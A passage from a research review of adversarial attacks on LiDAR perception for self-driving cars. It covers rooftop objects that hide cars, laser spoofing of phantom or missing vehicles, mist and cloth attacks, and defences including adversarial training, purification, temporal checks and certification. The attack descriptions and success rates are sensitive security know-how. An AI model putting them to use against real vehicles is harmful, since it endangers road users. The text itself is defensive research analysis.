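where $u_i$ is the beam's direction and $r_i$ the measured distance. A digital perturbation may move $p_i$ in any direction, but only by a few centimetres. A physical attacker can't change $u_i$, which leaves only $r_i$. That one number can change a great deal, though. If someone puts a box in front of a wall, every beam that hits the box may return a distance many metres shorter, and if they cover the wall with material that absorbs infrared light, its points disappear altogether.

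Most digital perturbations are physically impossible, and most physical attacks fall far outside a 5 cm limit, so training on 5 cm shifts doesn't guarantee any protection against them.

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks, describes how quickly spoofing has improved. Early devices added 100 to 200 false points to a scan, while later ones added 4,200 and more than 6,000. By comparison, Zhang, Hou and Yuan's digital injection attack on KITTI added 164. In one road test, the attacker followed the victim at about 5 km/h from 5 to 15 m behind. Spoofing hid objects in 94.1% of attempts and created false ones in 78.9%. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to inject a chosen shape, but researchers have still removed objects from their scans.

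### An object on the roof

*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* describes a single shape that hides any car that carries it on its roof from the detector. The researchers simulated how the sensor would scan the shape on thousands of cars from the KITTI dataset, and searched for the version that most reduced the detector's confidence. The shape fits in a 1.4 by 1.4 by 1 m box.

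It hid 77.3% of the cars that the standard version of PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above, had found without it, and 80.9% for a variant of PIXOR. Shapes optimised against PointPillars hid 57.5%, and those optimised against PointRCNN hid 32.3%. PointRCNN was the hardest to fool, although it is one of the most fragile detectors when an attacker moves points digitally. The researchers suggest that it resisted the shapes because it proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car produces too many proposals to suppress. A detector's ranking under digital attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it copes with physical objects.

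Despite the paper's title, Guesmi and Shafique list this attack among those that nobody tested in the physical world. Part of the danger doesn't need an attacker, because an ordinary couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR. Deforming the couch's surface by at most 3 cm raised this to 68.6%.

The researchers tried two defences on PIXOR. The simpler one, data augmentation, puts a randomly generated shape on one car in each training scan. The other, adversarial training, uses an inner attack that changes the shape to make the detector fail.

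Because the attacker uses the same object everywhere, the objective differs slightly from the usual min-max formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{M}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_j\oplus M,\, y_j)$$

Here $x_j\oplus M$ is the scan the sensor would record with object $M$ in scene $j$. The maximum is now outside the average, so the attacker has to find one object that works across all the scenes. This suits an inner attack that needs less computation, because training can keep one object and improve it a little at each step, while the original formula requires a new search for every scan. The researchers updated the object once per weight update and replaced it with a new random shape every 30 steps.

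The next table gives the share of cars hidden by each object, and average precision (AP) on ordinary scans.

| Rooftop object | No defence | Random shapes | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bicycle | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
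| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Clean AP | 74.37 | 74.92 | 73.97 |

Adversarial training does better against every object, but training on random shapes provides 95% of its benefit against the unrestricted attack. This supports Zhang, Hou and Yuan's view that the attack works because such objects are rare in training data. Training on random shapes also needs no inner attack, and clean accuracy rises slightly instead of falling, so it is a good first option for a team with limited computing power.

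These results are more convincing than many from the digital tests, because the researchers optimised a new shape against each defended model. PIXOR's input grid blocks gradients, so they had to use a genetic algorithm, which might miss more harmful shapes. But the genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient attack on the undefended PIXOR variant that passes gradients.

The furniture is also a modest test of transfer, since neither defence trained on couches or canoes. The canoe remained the most successful object, perhaps because, at 3.5 m long, it is larger than most of the training shapes. The researchers think full adversarial training, with a longer search at each step, might remove the remaining failures, but they tested only the version that needs less computing, and only on PIXOR.

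### Adding a camera

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) found that adding a camera can make a LiDAR detector easier to fool with a physical object, although the camera might be expected to expose the object. They attacked MMF, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features, with a simulated rooftop object whose shape and colours they optimised together. They counted an attack as successful if it hid the car underneath or created at least one false detection elsewhere.

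On XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicles, the attack succeeded 49.8% of the time. It succeeded 49.6% of the time when the researchers optimised the object against the camera features alone, and 15.3% of the time when they optimised it against the LiDAR features alone. A detector that used only LiDAR failed in 32.6% of cases. Adding a camera thus made the detector less vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, but the camera features were easier to attack.

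For adversarial training, Tu and colleagues kept updating the same object, five times for every update of the detector's weights. This variant of free adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate to 15.0%. They then added feature denoising, layers in the camera branch that average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image. This lowered the rate to 10.8%, while clean AP fell only from 84.64 to 83.97.

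With both defences, the share of hidden cars fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that created false detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. False detections were then the more common failure.

False detections persist because of how the detector combines its sensors. For each LiDAR point, it looks up the camera features at the matching pixel. If this match is wrong by a few pixels, a point far behind a car can pick up features from an object on the car's roof, and the detector may then report a vehicle in the distance. Small mismatches are common because the camera captures its image in an instant while the LiDAR is still turning. Adversarial training can make the network rely less on those features, but it doesn't correct the match. Tu and colleagues also warn that the defence is specific to the attack used in training and may not generalise to others.

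### Mist and smoke

Some physical attacks don't need a carefully designed shape. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues study water mist and smoke, which they call random objects. They recorded both around a parked car with a 32-beam LiDAR, trained a generative network to produce similar point clouds, and added these to cars in KITTI and nuScenes scans. When several points fell on one beam, they kept only the nearest, as a real sensor would.

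Across twelve detectors, clouds of mist covering two sides of each car hid 83% to 95% of the cars that the detector had found before, and similar clouds of smoke hid 76% to 93%. When mist covered only one side or corner, the attack's success rate against TED, one of the KITTI detectors, fell from 87% to between 55% and 61%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the detector PV-RCNN on a mixture of clean and misty scans and concluded that this makes it more robust. But they tested the new detector only on clean scans, so their experiment can't support that conclusion. On those scans, AP for cars hardly changed, rising from 98.72 to 98.98 on the easiest cars and falling from 90.02 to 89.99 on those of medium difficulty. This suggests that training on mist does little harm to accuracy in clear weather. Whether it helps in mist is unknown, although the success of random rooftop shapes makes it plausible.

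### Spoofed cars and missing cars

The largest test of spoofing is *ATLAS*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from Zhang, Hou and Yuan). It contains more than 460,000 scans, made by applying twelve simulated attacks to 195 Waymo driving sequences. Each attack runs for 32 scans (about 3.2 seconds), stops for 32 scans, and then repeats.

Six of the attacks inject a phantom car made of 100 to 1,000 points. The phantom either keeps its position relative to the victim's car or stays at a fixed place on the road. The other six attacks remove points from a 10° to 60° sector of the view, centred on a real vehicle. The benchmark's removal rates come from earlier measurements with spoofing hardware. A 20° sector loses all its points, and a 60° sector loses 90% of them.

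The table gives results for two removal attacks and for the phantom with the most points, fixed on the road. The clean scores are mAP on Waymo's harder category.

| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | Phantoms detected | Vehicles missed, 20° | Vehicles missed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
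| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The 20° removal attack is more effective than the 60° one because it removes every point in its sector. At 20 m, that sector is about 7 m wide, enough to cover a whole car. Adversarial training can't teach a network to find a car with no points in the current scan unless earlier scans or another sensor still show it. The 60° attack leaves about a tenth of the points, so training on such scans might help against it.

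*ATLAS* concludes that detectors with higher accuracy on clean scans resist removal attacks better and injection attacks worse. Among the nine detectors tested, those that ranked higher against one type of attack did tend to rank lower against the other, with one ranking explaining 87% of the variation in the other.

However, the results follow the number of scans a detector uses more closely than its clean accuracy. All four detectors that combine several scans accept more phantoms and miss fewer vehicles at 60° than the other five. DSVT is nearly as accurate as the best of the four, but its results resemble those of the weaker single-scan detectors. CenterPoint gives the most direct comparison, because the same basic network accepts 32% of phantoms with one scan and 45% with four.

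The detectors still depend mostly on the current scan. In one removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets after a single spoofed scan and about 90% once all four of its input scans were spoofed. The rate dropped to about 15% with the first clean scan, although the other three were still spoofed. An attacker therefore has to keep spoofing scans to keep most targets hidden, but even one spoofed scan causes many misses.

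Overall accuracy barely reflects the injection problem. MSF-8f detects 54% of the phantoms as cars, yet its mAP falls only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false car per scan makes little difference among so many real objects. The mAP ratio used in the digital tests would be 99.6%, which suggests near-perfect robustness, even though a phantom directly ahead could make the vehicle brake hard.

### Does pasting objects into training scans cause the weakness?

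Most driving scans contain only a few objects, so developers often copy the points of labelled cars and pedestrians from other scans and paste them in. This technique, ground-truth sampling, usually improves accuracy on scans that haven't been attacked. It can also produce impossible scans, such as one in which a car behind a wall is fully visible.

*ATLAS* blames this technique for the vulnerability to phantoms. Training teaches the detector that a pasted cluster of points is a real car. Injecting a recorded car into a scan is much like pasting one in, so a detector that has learned this well will also accept the attacker's phantom.

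The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark's developers didn't test it directly by training a detector with and without pasting. They inferred it from an experiment with Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), a module that predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects and filters out points that don't fit. They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data.

LOT lowered the share of missed vehicles by an average of 2.0 percentage points across the six removal attacks, with most of the gain at 50° and 60°. Across the six injection attacks, however, it raised the share of detected phantoms by an average of 2.4 points. The developers argue that errors building up over time can't explain this increase, because LOT works within a single scan, and that pasting is the more likely cause.

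Better car detection could be a simpler explanation. LOT raised PHiM's clean mAP from 48.97 to 54.28, and the phantoms are recordings of real cars, so the improved detector would probably find more of them even if nobody had pasted objects into its training scans.

LOT was trained without spoofed scans, so it isn't adversarial training, and *ATLAS* tests no other mitigation. *ATLAS* does call for changes to training. Training on spoofed scans is an obvious candidate, but phantoms create a labeling problem that moved points don't.

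Suppose that a certain pattern of points is a real or pasted car in a share $q$ of the training scans, and a phantom, labelled as empty road, in the rest. If the detector gives the pattern a confidence of $p$, its average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. If half of the examples are phantoms, the detector learns a confidence of 0.5 for the real cars too. Training can teach it to reject phantoms without rejecting cars only if something distinguishes them, such as a car that appears from nowhere between two scans, or one that the camera doesn't show. The detector also has to use that information. LoGoNet has a camera and still accepts 37% of the phantoms, because it adds image features to the LiDAR features without checking whether the two agree.

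### A favourable result, for localisation

The most encouraging result for training on attacked scans comes from localisation, in which a car works out its position by lining up its current scan with an earlier scan or a map. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, attack networks that match points $p_i$ in one scan with points $q_i$ in another. The position then comes from the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

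$$\sum_i w_i\,\|Rp_i+t-q_i\|^2$$

where $w_i$ is the network's confidence in each match. The attack hides the roadside regions that contain the most useful matches, so the network has to rely on worse ones.

Simulated attacks on KITTI scans reduced the share of scan pairs that HRegNet aligned to within 0.5° and 0.3 m from 66.3% to 52.6%. The share fell from 72.9% to 56.9% for D3Feat and from 94.4% to 78.9% for GeoTransformer. These are the worst results over a range of attack sizes.

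Lao and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on 200 to 1,000 attacked samples, with five regions hidden in each. With 1,000 samples, HRegNet and D3Feat lined up almost as many pairs under attack as they had without one. GeoTransformer got most of its improvement from the first 200. The attack did not use the fine-tuned weights during training, so the fine-tuning took far less computation than it would have with a full inner attack. It also needed no human annotation, because the correct answer is the car's own movement, which satellite positioning and motion sensors can supply.

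However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and Lao and colleagues don't state whether they chose the hidden regions again for the fine-tuned networks. After fine-tuning, HRegNet's average position error under attack was lower than its error without an attack before fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training itself. A comparison with networks fine-tuned on clean scans would have shown how much.

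The researchers also attacked a real vehicle by covering roadside objects with absorbent cloth. Hiding a single region raised GeoTransformer's position error for one pair of scans from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. They tested only the original networks, so it isn't known from this experiment whether fine-tuning on simulated attacks helps against real cloth.

The defence also applies only to systems that learn. Autoware, an open driving platform, localises the car with a conventional algorithm, which has no network to fine-tune. A simulated version of the attack still caused a localisation error of up to 0.5 m in Autoware.

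Detection and segmentation may be harder to repair in this way. A localisation network can use other parts of the street in place of the hidden regions, because any fixed surface helps to determine the car's position. But if a pedestrian's points are missing, a detector can't use points from a nearby building to find the pedestrian.

### From digital training to physical tests

The successful defences here all trained on simulations of the attack they later faced. They show that a detector can learn to cope with rooftop objects, and a localisation network with hidden regions, but they do not show that training on shifted or deleted points would have had the same effect. This question has received little attention. Guesmi and Shafique's survey lists 13 attacks against LiDAR-only perception, but few of them come with any discussion of adversarial training.

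Protection learned in simulation may not carry over to a real sensor either. A real LiDAR samples an object with a limited number of beams, so it may miss the small details that made the object's shape harmful in simulation. The survey describes a method that rebuilds adversarial objects from larger, simpler surfaces, which raised their success rate by 38.64% on average. A detector trained against the original shapes might therefore learn to resist details that the sensor never records, yet remain vulnerable to the simpler surfaces.

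A first test of whether digital training transfers to physical attacks would take fairly little computing. A team could train detectors on Waymo against moved, removed and added points, then run them on the *ATLAS* scans alongside ordinarily trained versions. Running them on the scans would need only forward passes. Training against removed points seems the most likely to help, especially with the 60° attack, which leaves some of the vehicle visible. Training against moved points seems the least likely to help, because learning to tolerate 5 cm errors does not prepare a detector to reject a complete, well-formed phantom car.

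## Which other defences avoid these costs, and what do they cost instead?

Adversarial training needs labelled scans and a lot of computation, and it protects mainly against attacks that resemble those in training. Most other defences don't change the detector's weights. They clean the scan before detection, check whether a detected object is physically plausible, or prove that small changes to the scan can't alter the output. All of these defences can be judged by whether they need labels, how much computation they take to train and to run on the road, and how well they handle attacks they weren't designed for and attackers who know about them.

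### Turning the scan before detection

The least demanding defence is to transform the scan. Zhang, Hou and Yuan rotated each attacked scan by 22.5° about the vertical axis, ran the detector, and rotated the predicted boxes back. They also tried flipping the scan, enlarging it by 2.5%, keeping a random 95% of the points, and removing outliers. These transformations need no labels or training, and rotating 104,000 points takes almost no computation compared with running a detector.

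The table gives the mAP ratio averaged over their eight detectors. In the last column, the attacker knows the transformation.

| Transformation | Points moved | Points removed | Points added | Points moved, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 62.3% | 81.9% | 47.3% |
| Rotation | 59.9% | 63.0% | 86.4% | 47.8% |
| Flipping | 57.4% | 62.2% | 86.3% | 47.1% |
| Enlarging | 54.1% | 63.3% | 87.6% | 47.5% |
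| Random sampling | 51.7% | 62.0% | 85.1% | 47.5% |
| Outlier removal | 47.8% | 60.8% | 83.6% | 44.2% |

PointPillars benefits most. When an attack moves points, rotation raises its ratio from 7.28% to 59.52%, not far below the roughly 73% it keeps after adversarial training. The attack probably depends on which points share a pillar, and rotation regroups them. Enlarging the scan by only 2.5% raises the ratio to 52.13%, since it shifts a point at a distance of 20 m by half a metre.

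Against removed points, no transformation helps much, because none of them restores a deleted point. Sampling and outlier removal delete even more.

The gain against moved points disappears once the attacker knows about the defence. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan computed the attack on the already rotated scan, PointPillars fell back to 7.66%. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Here the key would be the rotation angle, which is fixed at 22.5° and so offers little protection.

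Choosing a new random angle for each scan would hide more from the attacker, but the attacker could average the gradient over many angles. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested this kind of averaging against a different random defence, which adds 1 cm of noise to each coordinate. The average ratio was 45.9%, slightly worse than with no defence. Their adaptive tests cover only moved points, so rotation may still offer some protection against added points.

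### Purification with an unrolled optimisation

Purification tries to remove the alteration itself. In their 2025 paper, Gkillas and colleagues propose DU-AP, short for deep unrolled adversarial purification, which cleans a range image before the segmentation network LENet processes it. It starts from an optimisation problem. Given the attacked image $Y_n$, find the image $Y$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Y_n-Y\|^2+\lambda R(Y)+\mu\|DY\|^2$$

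The first term keeps the result close to the input image. $R$, which the network learns from data, penalises images that don't look like clean range images. $D$ takes the difference between horizontally neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth surfaces.

The smoothness term is not enough on its own. A pedestrian 12 m away in front of a wall 20 m away creates an 8 m jump between neighbouring pixels. Because the term squares differences, it penalises that jump 6,400 times as much as a 10 cm alteration, so smoothing alone would blur the pedestrian into the wall before it removed the attack. The learned penalty therefore has to preserve such edges.

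DU-AP solves the problem approximately, as follows.

1. Introduce a second image $B$ for the learned penalty to work on, and add a cost $\frac{b}{2}\|B-Y\|^2$ that keeps it close to $Y$.
2. Hold $B$ fixed and improve $Y$ with one gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$Y\leftarrow Y-\eta\left[(Y-Y_n)+b(Y-B)+2\mu D^{\top}DY\right]$$

3. Hold $Y$ fixed and improve $B$ by passing $Y$ through a small denoising network, $B\leftarrow G(Y)$.
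4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 five times, then give the result to LENet.

An ordinary solver would repeat these steps until the image stopped changing. "Unrolling" fixes the number of repetitions at five and treats them as layers of one network, so training can adjust the network's settings. The step above follows from the objective, but Gkillas and colleagues print it with the opposite sign on $B$. That sign would push the two images apart, so it is probably a misprint.

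They compared DU-AP with ATOP, a defence from image research that combines adversarial training with a purifier based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). The table shows the share of lost mIoU that each defence recovers, the same measure used in the earlier results for adversarial retraining.

| Dataset | Budget | DU-AP mIoU | ATOP mIoU | DU-AP share | ATOP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
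| SemanticPOSS | 3 | 0.471 | 0.458 | 57% | 47% |
| SemanticPOSS | 6 | 0.460 | 0.445 | 59% | 49% |
| SemanticPOSS | 9 | 0.451 | 0.438 | 58% | 51% |
| SemanticKITTI | 3 | 0.609 | 0.587 | 74% | 59% |
| SemanticKITTI | 6 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 70% | 59% |
| SemanticKITTI | 9 | 0.575 | 0.561 | 69% | 63% |

DU-AP restores over 60% of the lost overlap on SemanticKITTI. Gkillas and colleagues say it does so consistently, but that slightly overstates its results on SemanticPOSS. DU-AP still does better in every row than adversarial retraining, which restored 40% to 50%.

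DU-AP also keeps its benefit better than retraining does when the sensor changes. At a budget of 3, it added 0.076 to the score on the test vehicle, about the same as the 0.073 it added on SemanticPOSS, while the gain from retraining shrank. But the vehicle's score only reached 0.401, where 1 means full agreement with LENet's output on clean scans.

### What DU-AP needs, and what nobody has tested

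Gkillas and colleagues don't state the loss or the training pairs for DU-AP. A denoiser can learn from pairs of attacked and clean images, with the clean image as the target, so it doesn't need people to label points. Their attack uses the true labels, but LENet's predictions on the clean scan could replace them. If they trained DU-AP through LENet's segmentation loss instead, it would need labels.

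Training should also take much less computation than adversarial training. LENet's weights stay fixed, so a team could attack each scan once and store the result. A 40-round attack would then take 40 pairs of forward and backward passes through LENet per scan, compared with 3,200 if the team repeated it in each of 80 epochs.

The paper's figures leave it somewhat unclear how much computing DU-AP needs to run. DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters, compared with 4 million for LENet and 5 million for ATOP. That is 1.25% of LENet's size, though the paper gives the figure as less than 1%. The parameter count also doesn't quite fit the description of the network, because five ordinary convolutional layers with 64 filters of 3 by 3 would have more than 100,000 weights.

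The number of weights is a poor guide to speed, since a convolution uses each weight at every pixel. If DU-AP applies all 50,000 weights to each of 64 × 1,024 pixels in each of its five rounds, one scan takes about 16 billion multiplications. The researchers ran it on a vehicle's onboard computer and call it real-time, but they don't report the time per scan. They also don't report a score for clean scans that have passed through DU-AP, although nearly all of a car's scans would be clean.

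The tests use only one attack, PGD on the range image, at several budgets. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a later paper by largely the same team, found that Square Attack does far more damage to LENet than PGD, but it didn't test any defence. DU-AP may also defend poorly against Square Attack. If the attack shifts a whole square of pixels by the same amount, the differences between neighbours inside the square don't change, so the smoothness term reacts only to the square's edges.

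They also did not test an attacker who knows about the purifier. Such an attack would be easy to build because DU-AP consists of ordinary network layers, so gradients pass through it. *LiDAR-SHIELD* connects to a model through three web requests, for its description, its output and its gradient. A team could connect DU-AP and LENet to it as a single model and run PGD and Square Attack on the pair. Until someone does, the collapse of the rotation defence is a reason to doubt the recovered shares above.

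### Purifiers that generate a new scan

Diffusion purifiers add enough random noise to an attacked scan to mask the attacker's changes, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The result should look like an ordinary scan and no longer contain those changes.

The amount of noise is a compromise. Noise of 10 cm per point can hide a 10 cm adversarial shift, but it also hides much of the difference between eight points on a pedestrian and eight points on a bush. If the model then restores the pedestrian's points as a bush, the defence itself has removed the pedestrian from the scan.

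Most work on purification concerns single objects. *PointDP* (2022) uses diffusion to protect object classifiers, and its tests showed that two earlier purifiers, IF-Defense and LPC, were vulnerable to stronger attacks. *PCLD* (2024) cleans the features inside the classifier, layer by layer, and reports results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers in LiDAR detectors, notes that the older purifiers were built for objects of a few thousand points and that their behaviour on full driving scenes is largely unknown.

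Researchers have also built diffusion purifiers for LiDAR detection, including LiDAR-SPD (2025). According to Gkillas and colleagues, these purifiers work on raw points, features or voxels, and need networks far larger than the ones they protect, which rules them out on a car's computer. Gkillas and colleagues were promoting a small purifier and based this claim on network size, without running the diffusion purifiers. The claim is plausible because every denoising step needs its own pass through the diffusion model.

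Every purifier removes what looks wrong. *Mirage* argues that its trigger survives purification because it is plausible scene geometry rather than statistical noise. The same reasoning applies to a spoofed phantom copied from a real car. Its points are all where a car's points should be, so a purifier has no basis for removing them.

### Comparing each scan with the last ten

A spoofed car may look perfect in one LiDAR scan but be missing from earlier ones. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses this missing history to identify spoofed objects without relying on the object detector.

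1. Keep the last ten scans, which cover about a second.
2. Estimate how each point moves from one scan to the next. A small network does this, but it trains on the spot for each new pair of scans, in 30 iterations and without labels.
3. Carry the older points forward along these movements, which gives a prediction of the current scan.
4. Merge the prediction with the scan that actually arrives, and group nearby points into clusters.
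5. Delete every cluster that contains a predicted point, since something was already there. Any cluster left over consists only of new points, and too many of these raise an alarm.

Step 2 is vulnerable to the attack itself. The network moves old points towards the nearest new ones, so a phantom can attract points from real objects and appear to have a past. Cho and colleagues therefore add a penalty on neighbours that move differently:

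$$L_{\mathrm{coh}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,\|f(p_i)-f(p_j)\|^2$$

$f(p_i)$ is the estimated movement of point $p_i$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i$ and $p_j$ belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Points on one car then have to move together, so a phantom can't easily pull the estimates for some of them away from the rest.

The ADoPT evaluation used nuScenes scans with injected objects of up to 200 points (dense) or up to 64 points (sparse). The comparison includes 3D-TC2, which checks whether detected boxes move consistently, and CARLO, an occlusion check described below. The table gives the share of scans on which each defence raised an alarm.

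| Scans | ADoPT | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense settings | 4.5% | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| Dense car | 97.2% | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Dense cyclist | 98.3% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% |
| Dense pedestrian | 95.2% | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Clean, sparse settings | 9.3% | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| Sparse car | 85.4% | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% |

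ADoPT is much better at finding false pedestrians, which detectors often fail to box accurately, but its false alarms are still a serious problem. At ten scans per second, a rate of 4.5% means 27 false alarms a minute, and almost no real journey includes an attack. Cho and colleagues also used different clustering thresholds for dense and sparse attacks. The type of attack can't be known in advance, so a car would have to run both settings and would produce the false alarms of both.

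The method is also slow. It takes 2.1 seconds on a server, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time. Merging nearby points cuts the time to 0.7 seconds but lowers detection accuracy to about 87% of its original level.

The injected objects appear in a single scan, whereas the phantoms in *ATLAS* last for 32 scans. If ADoPT misses a phantom at first, the phantom enters the history and makes its later appearances look genuine. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points at once to keep the history clean. This could be dangerous, because a child who steps out from behind a parked van also has no history, and a false alarm would delete a real pedestrian's points.

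The paper doesn't test an adaptive attacker, but its failure cases suggest a strategy for one. A phantom that touches a real object joins that object's cluster and raises no alarm. The paper treats this as harmless because a real object is there anyway. That seems right for a phantom on a parked car, but not for one that extends a roadside barrier into the lane.

A simpler filter that ignores low-confidence boxes wouldn't replace these checks, because in *ATLAS* most detectors gave at least a fifth of the detected phantoms a confidence above 0.7.

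### Looking for points behind the object

A real car blocks the laser, so the sensor should record few points behind it. A phantom made of a few dozen points blocks nothing, and most of the beams that pass through its box hit the road or wall behind. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* turns this into CARLO, which checks each detected box. One version of the check computes

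$$\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the beams that cross the box}}$$

and rejects the detection if the ratio is too high. CARLO needs no labels or training, and it works with any detector. The same paper also proposes sequential view fusion, which builds the idea into the network. It first gives each point a confidence score in the sensor's front view and then detects objects in 3D, but this requires training a new model.

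The check weakens with distance because the number of beams that hit a car falls with the square of its distance. A car that returns 800 points at 10 m returns only about 50 at 40 m, so an attacker with 60 false points leaves an obvious gap in the box at 10 m but fills it at 40 m. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that beyond the area directly in front of the car, simple spoofing succeeds about as often with CARLO as without it. Newer spoofers that inject thousands of points could probably fill the box at close range too.

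The same paper describes how an attacker can also make CARLO discard a real car as fake by placing false points behind it, in no particular pattern. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports a related failure under removal attacks. PointPillars sometimes still detects an obstacle that has lost most of its points, but CARLO classifies that detection as spoofing and deletes it, leaving the vehicle using it less safe than it would be without the defence.

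CARLO looks even worse in Cho and colleagues' results, where it raised about as many alarms on clean scans as on attacked ones. Their test probably put CARLO at a disadvantage, because it used a sparse 32-beam sensor and included false pedestrians and cyclists, while CARLO was designed to catch spoofed vehicles.

Other checks need more equipment. Guesmi and Shafique describe one in which nearby vehicles exchange scans and look for discrepancies. An attacker targeting one sensor would struggle to fool all the vehicles' sensors, but the defence only works when other equipped vehicles are close by.

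### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that changes to the input within a stated limit cannot change the output. The proof holds for any attack within that limit, including adaptive attacks and ones not yet invented.

PointGuard (2021) gives such a guarantee for classifying single objects. It takes many random samples of $k$ points from the object, classifies each one, and chooses the class with the most votes. Here is a simplified version of the argument for an attacker who alters $t$ of the object's $N$ points.

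1. A random sample misses every altered point with a probability of about $q=(1-t/N)^k$.
2. The attack can't affect those samples, so it changes the vote share of any class by at most $1-q$.
3. If the winning class leads the runner-up by more than $2(1-q)$, it still wins.

With $N=1{,}024$, $k=16$ and $t=10$, $q$ is about 0.85, so a lead of 30 percentage points is enough. The proof holds however far the points move, and similar reasoning covers added and deleted points.

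Voting over random samples of points doesn't extend easily to a street scan. To withstand changes to 2% of the points, the chance $q$ that a sample contains no changed points must exceed 0.5, or even a unanimous vote isn't safe. Since $0.98^{34}$ is about 0.5, each sample could contain at most 34 of the scan's 104,000 points, which is too few to find a pedestrian when they are spread over a whole street. A detector also outputs a list of boxes, so there is no single class to vote on.

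*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists PointGuard under randomised smoothing, a family of defences that average a model's answers over random versions of the input. The usual version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, gives the resulting guarantee as

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

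$p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the noisy copies, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No alteration with a total length below $r$ can change the answer.

Because $r$ limits the total length of the shift across all points, the guarantee for each point weakens as the number of points grows. With $\sigma=5$ cm and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $r$ is 6.4 cm. If the attacker moves all $N$ points equally, each may move only $r/\sqrt{N}$, which is 2 mm for an object of 1,024 points and 0.2 mm for a scan of 104,000. To certify that scan against 5 cm shifts of every point, $r$ would have to be about 16 m. At the same vote shares, that would require noise of almost 13 m per coordinate, which would obliterate the scene.

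A newer certified defence, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025), divides each object into 32 smaller point clouds and outperforms randomised smoothing at every budget tested, but it still classifies only single objects from ModelNet40.

Robustness certificates exist for image segmentation. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), certifying every pixel at once with plain smoothing takes too many samples, so an earlier method certifies only some of the pixels. The same difficulty would arise with LiDAR. If each guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 104 of the 104,000 points would have a false guarantee.

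Certifying inputs with randomized smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that a certificate typically takes tens of thousands of passes through the model per input. At ten LiDAR scans a second, that is at least 100,000 passes every second. Smoothing also often relies on training with added noise, which takes computation and can lower accuracy on clean inputs. Their own method cuts the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold and avoids the noisy training, but they tested it on photographs. No certificate for LiDAR detection or segmentation appears to have been published.

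### Combining them with adversarial training

All these defences could run alongside adversarial training, but LiDAR researchers have measured very few combinations. One is ATOP, which trains a purifier adversarially. It recovered more than adversarial retraining in every row but less than DU-AP, which is much smaller. In the other, adding feature denoising to adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate by about four more percentage points on Tu and colleagues' detector, which also uses a camera.

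Combining DU-AP with an adversarially trained LENet looks worth trying because each defence does better on a different class. On SemanticPOSS at budget 6, DU-AP raised the IoU for people from 0.671 to 0.743, while retraining reached 0.698. For cars, DU-AP reached only 0.547, against 0.671 for retraining. The team would have to retrain LENet on purified scans, since it would receive those on the road.

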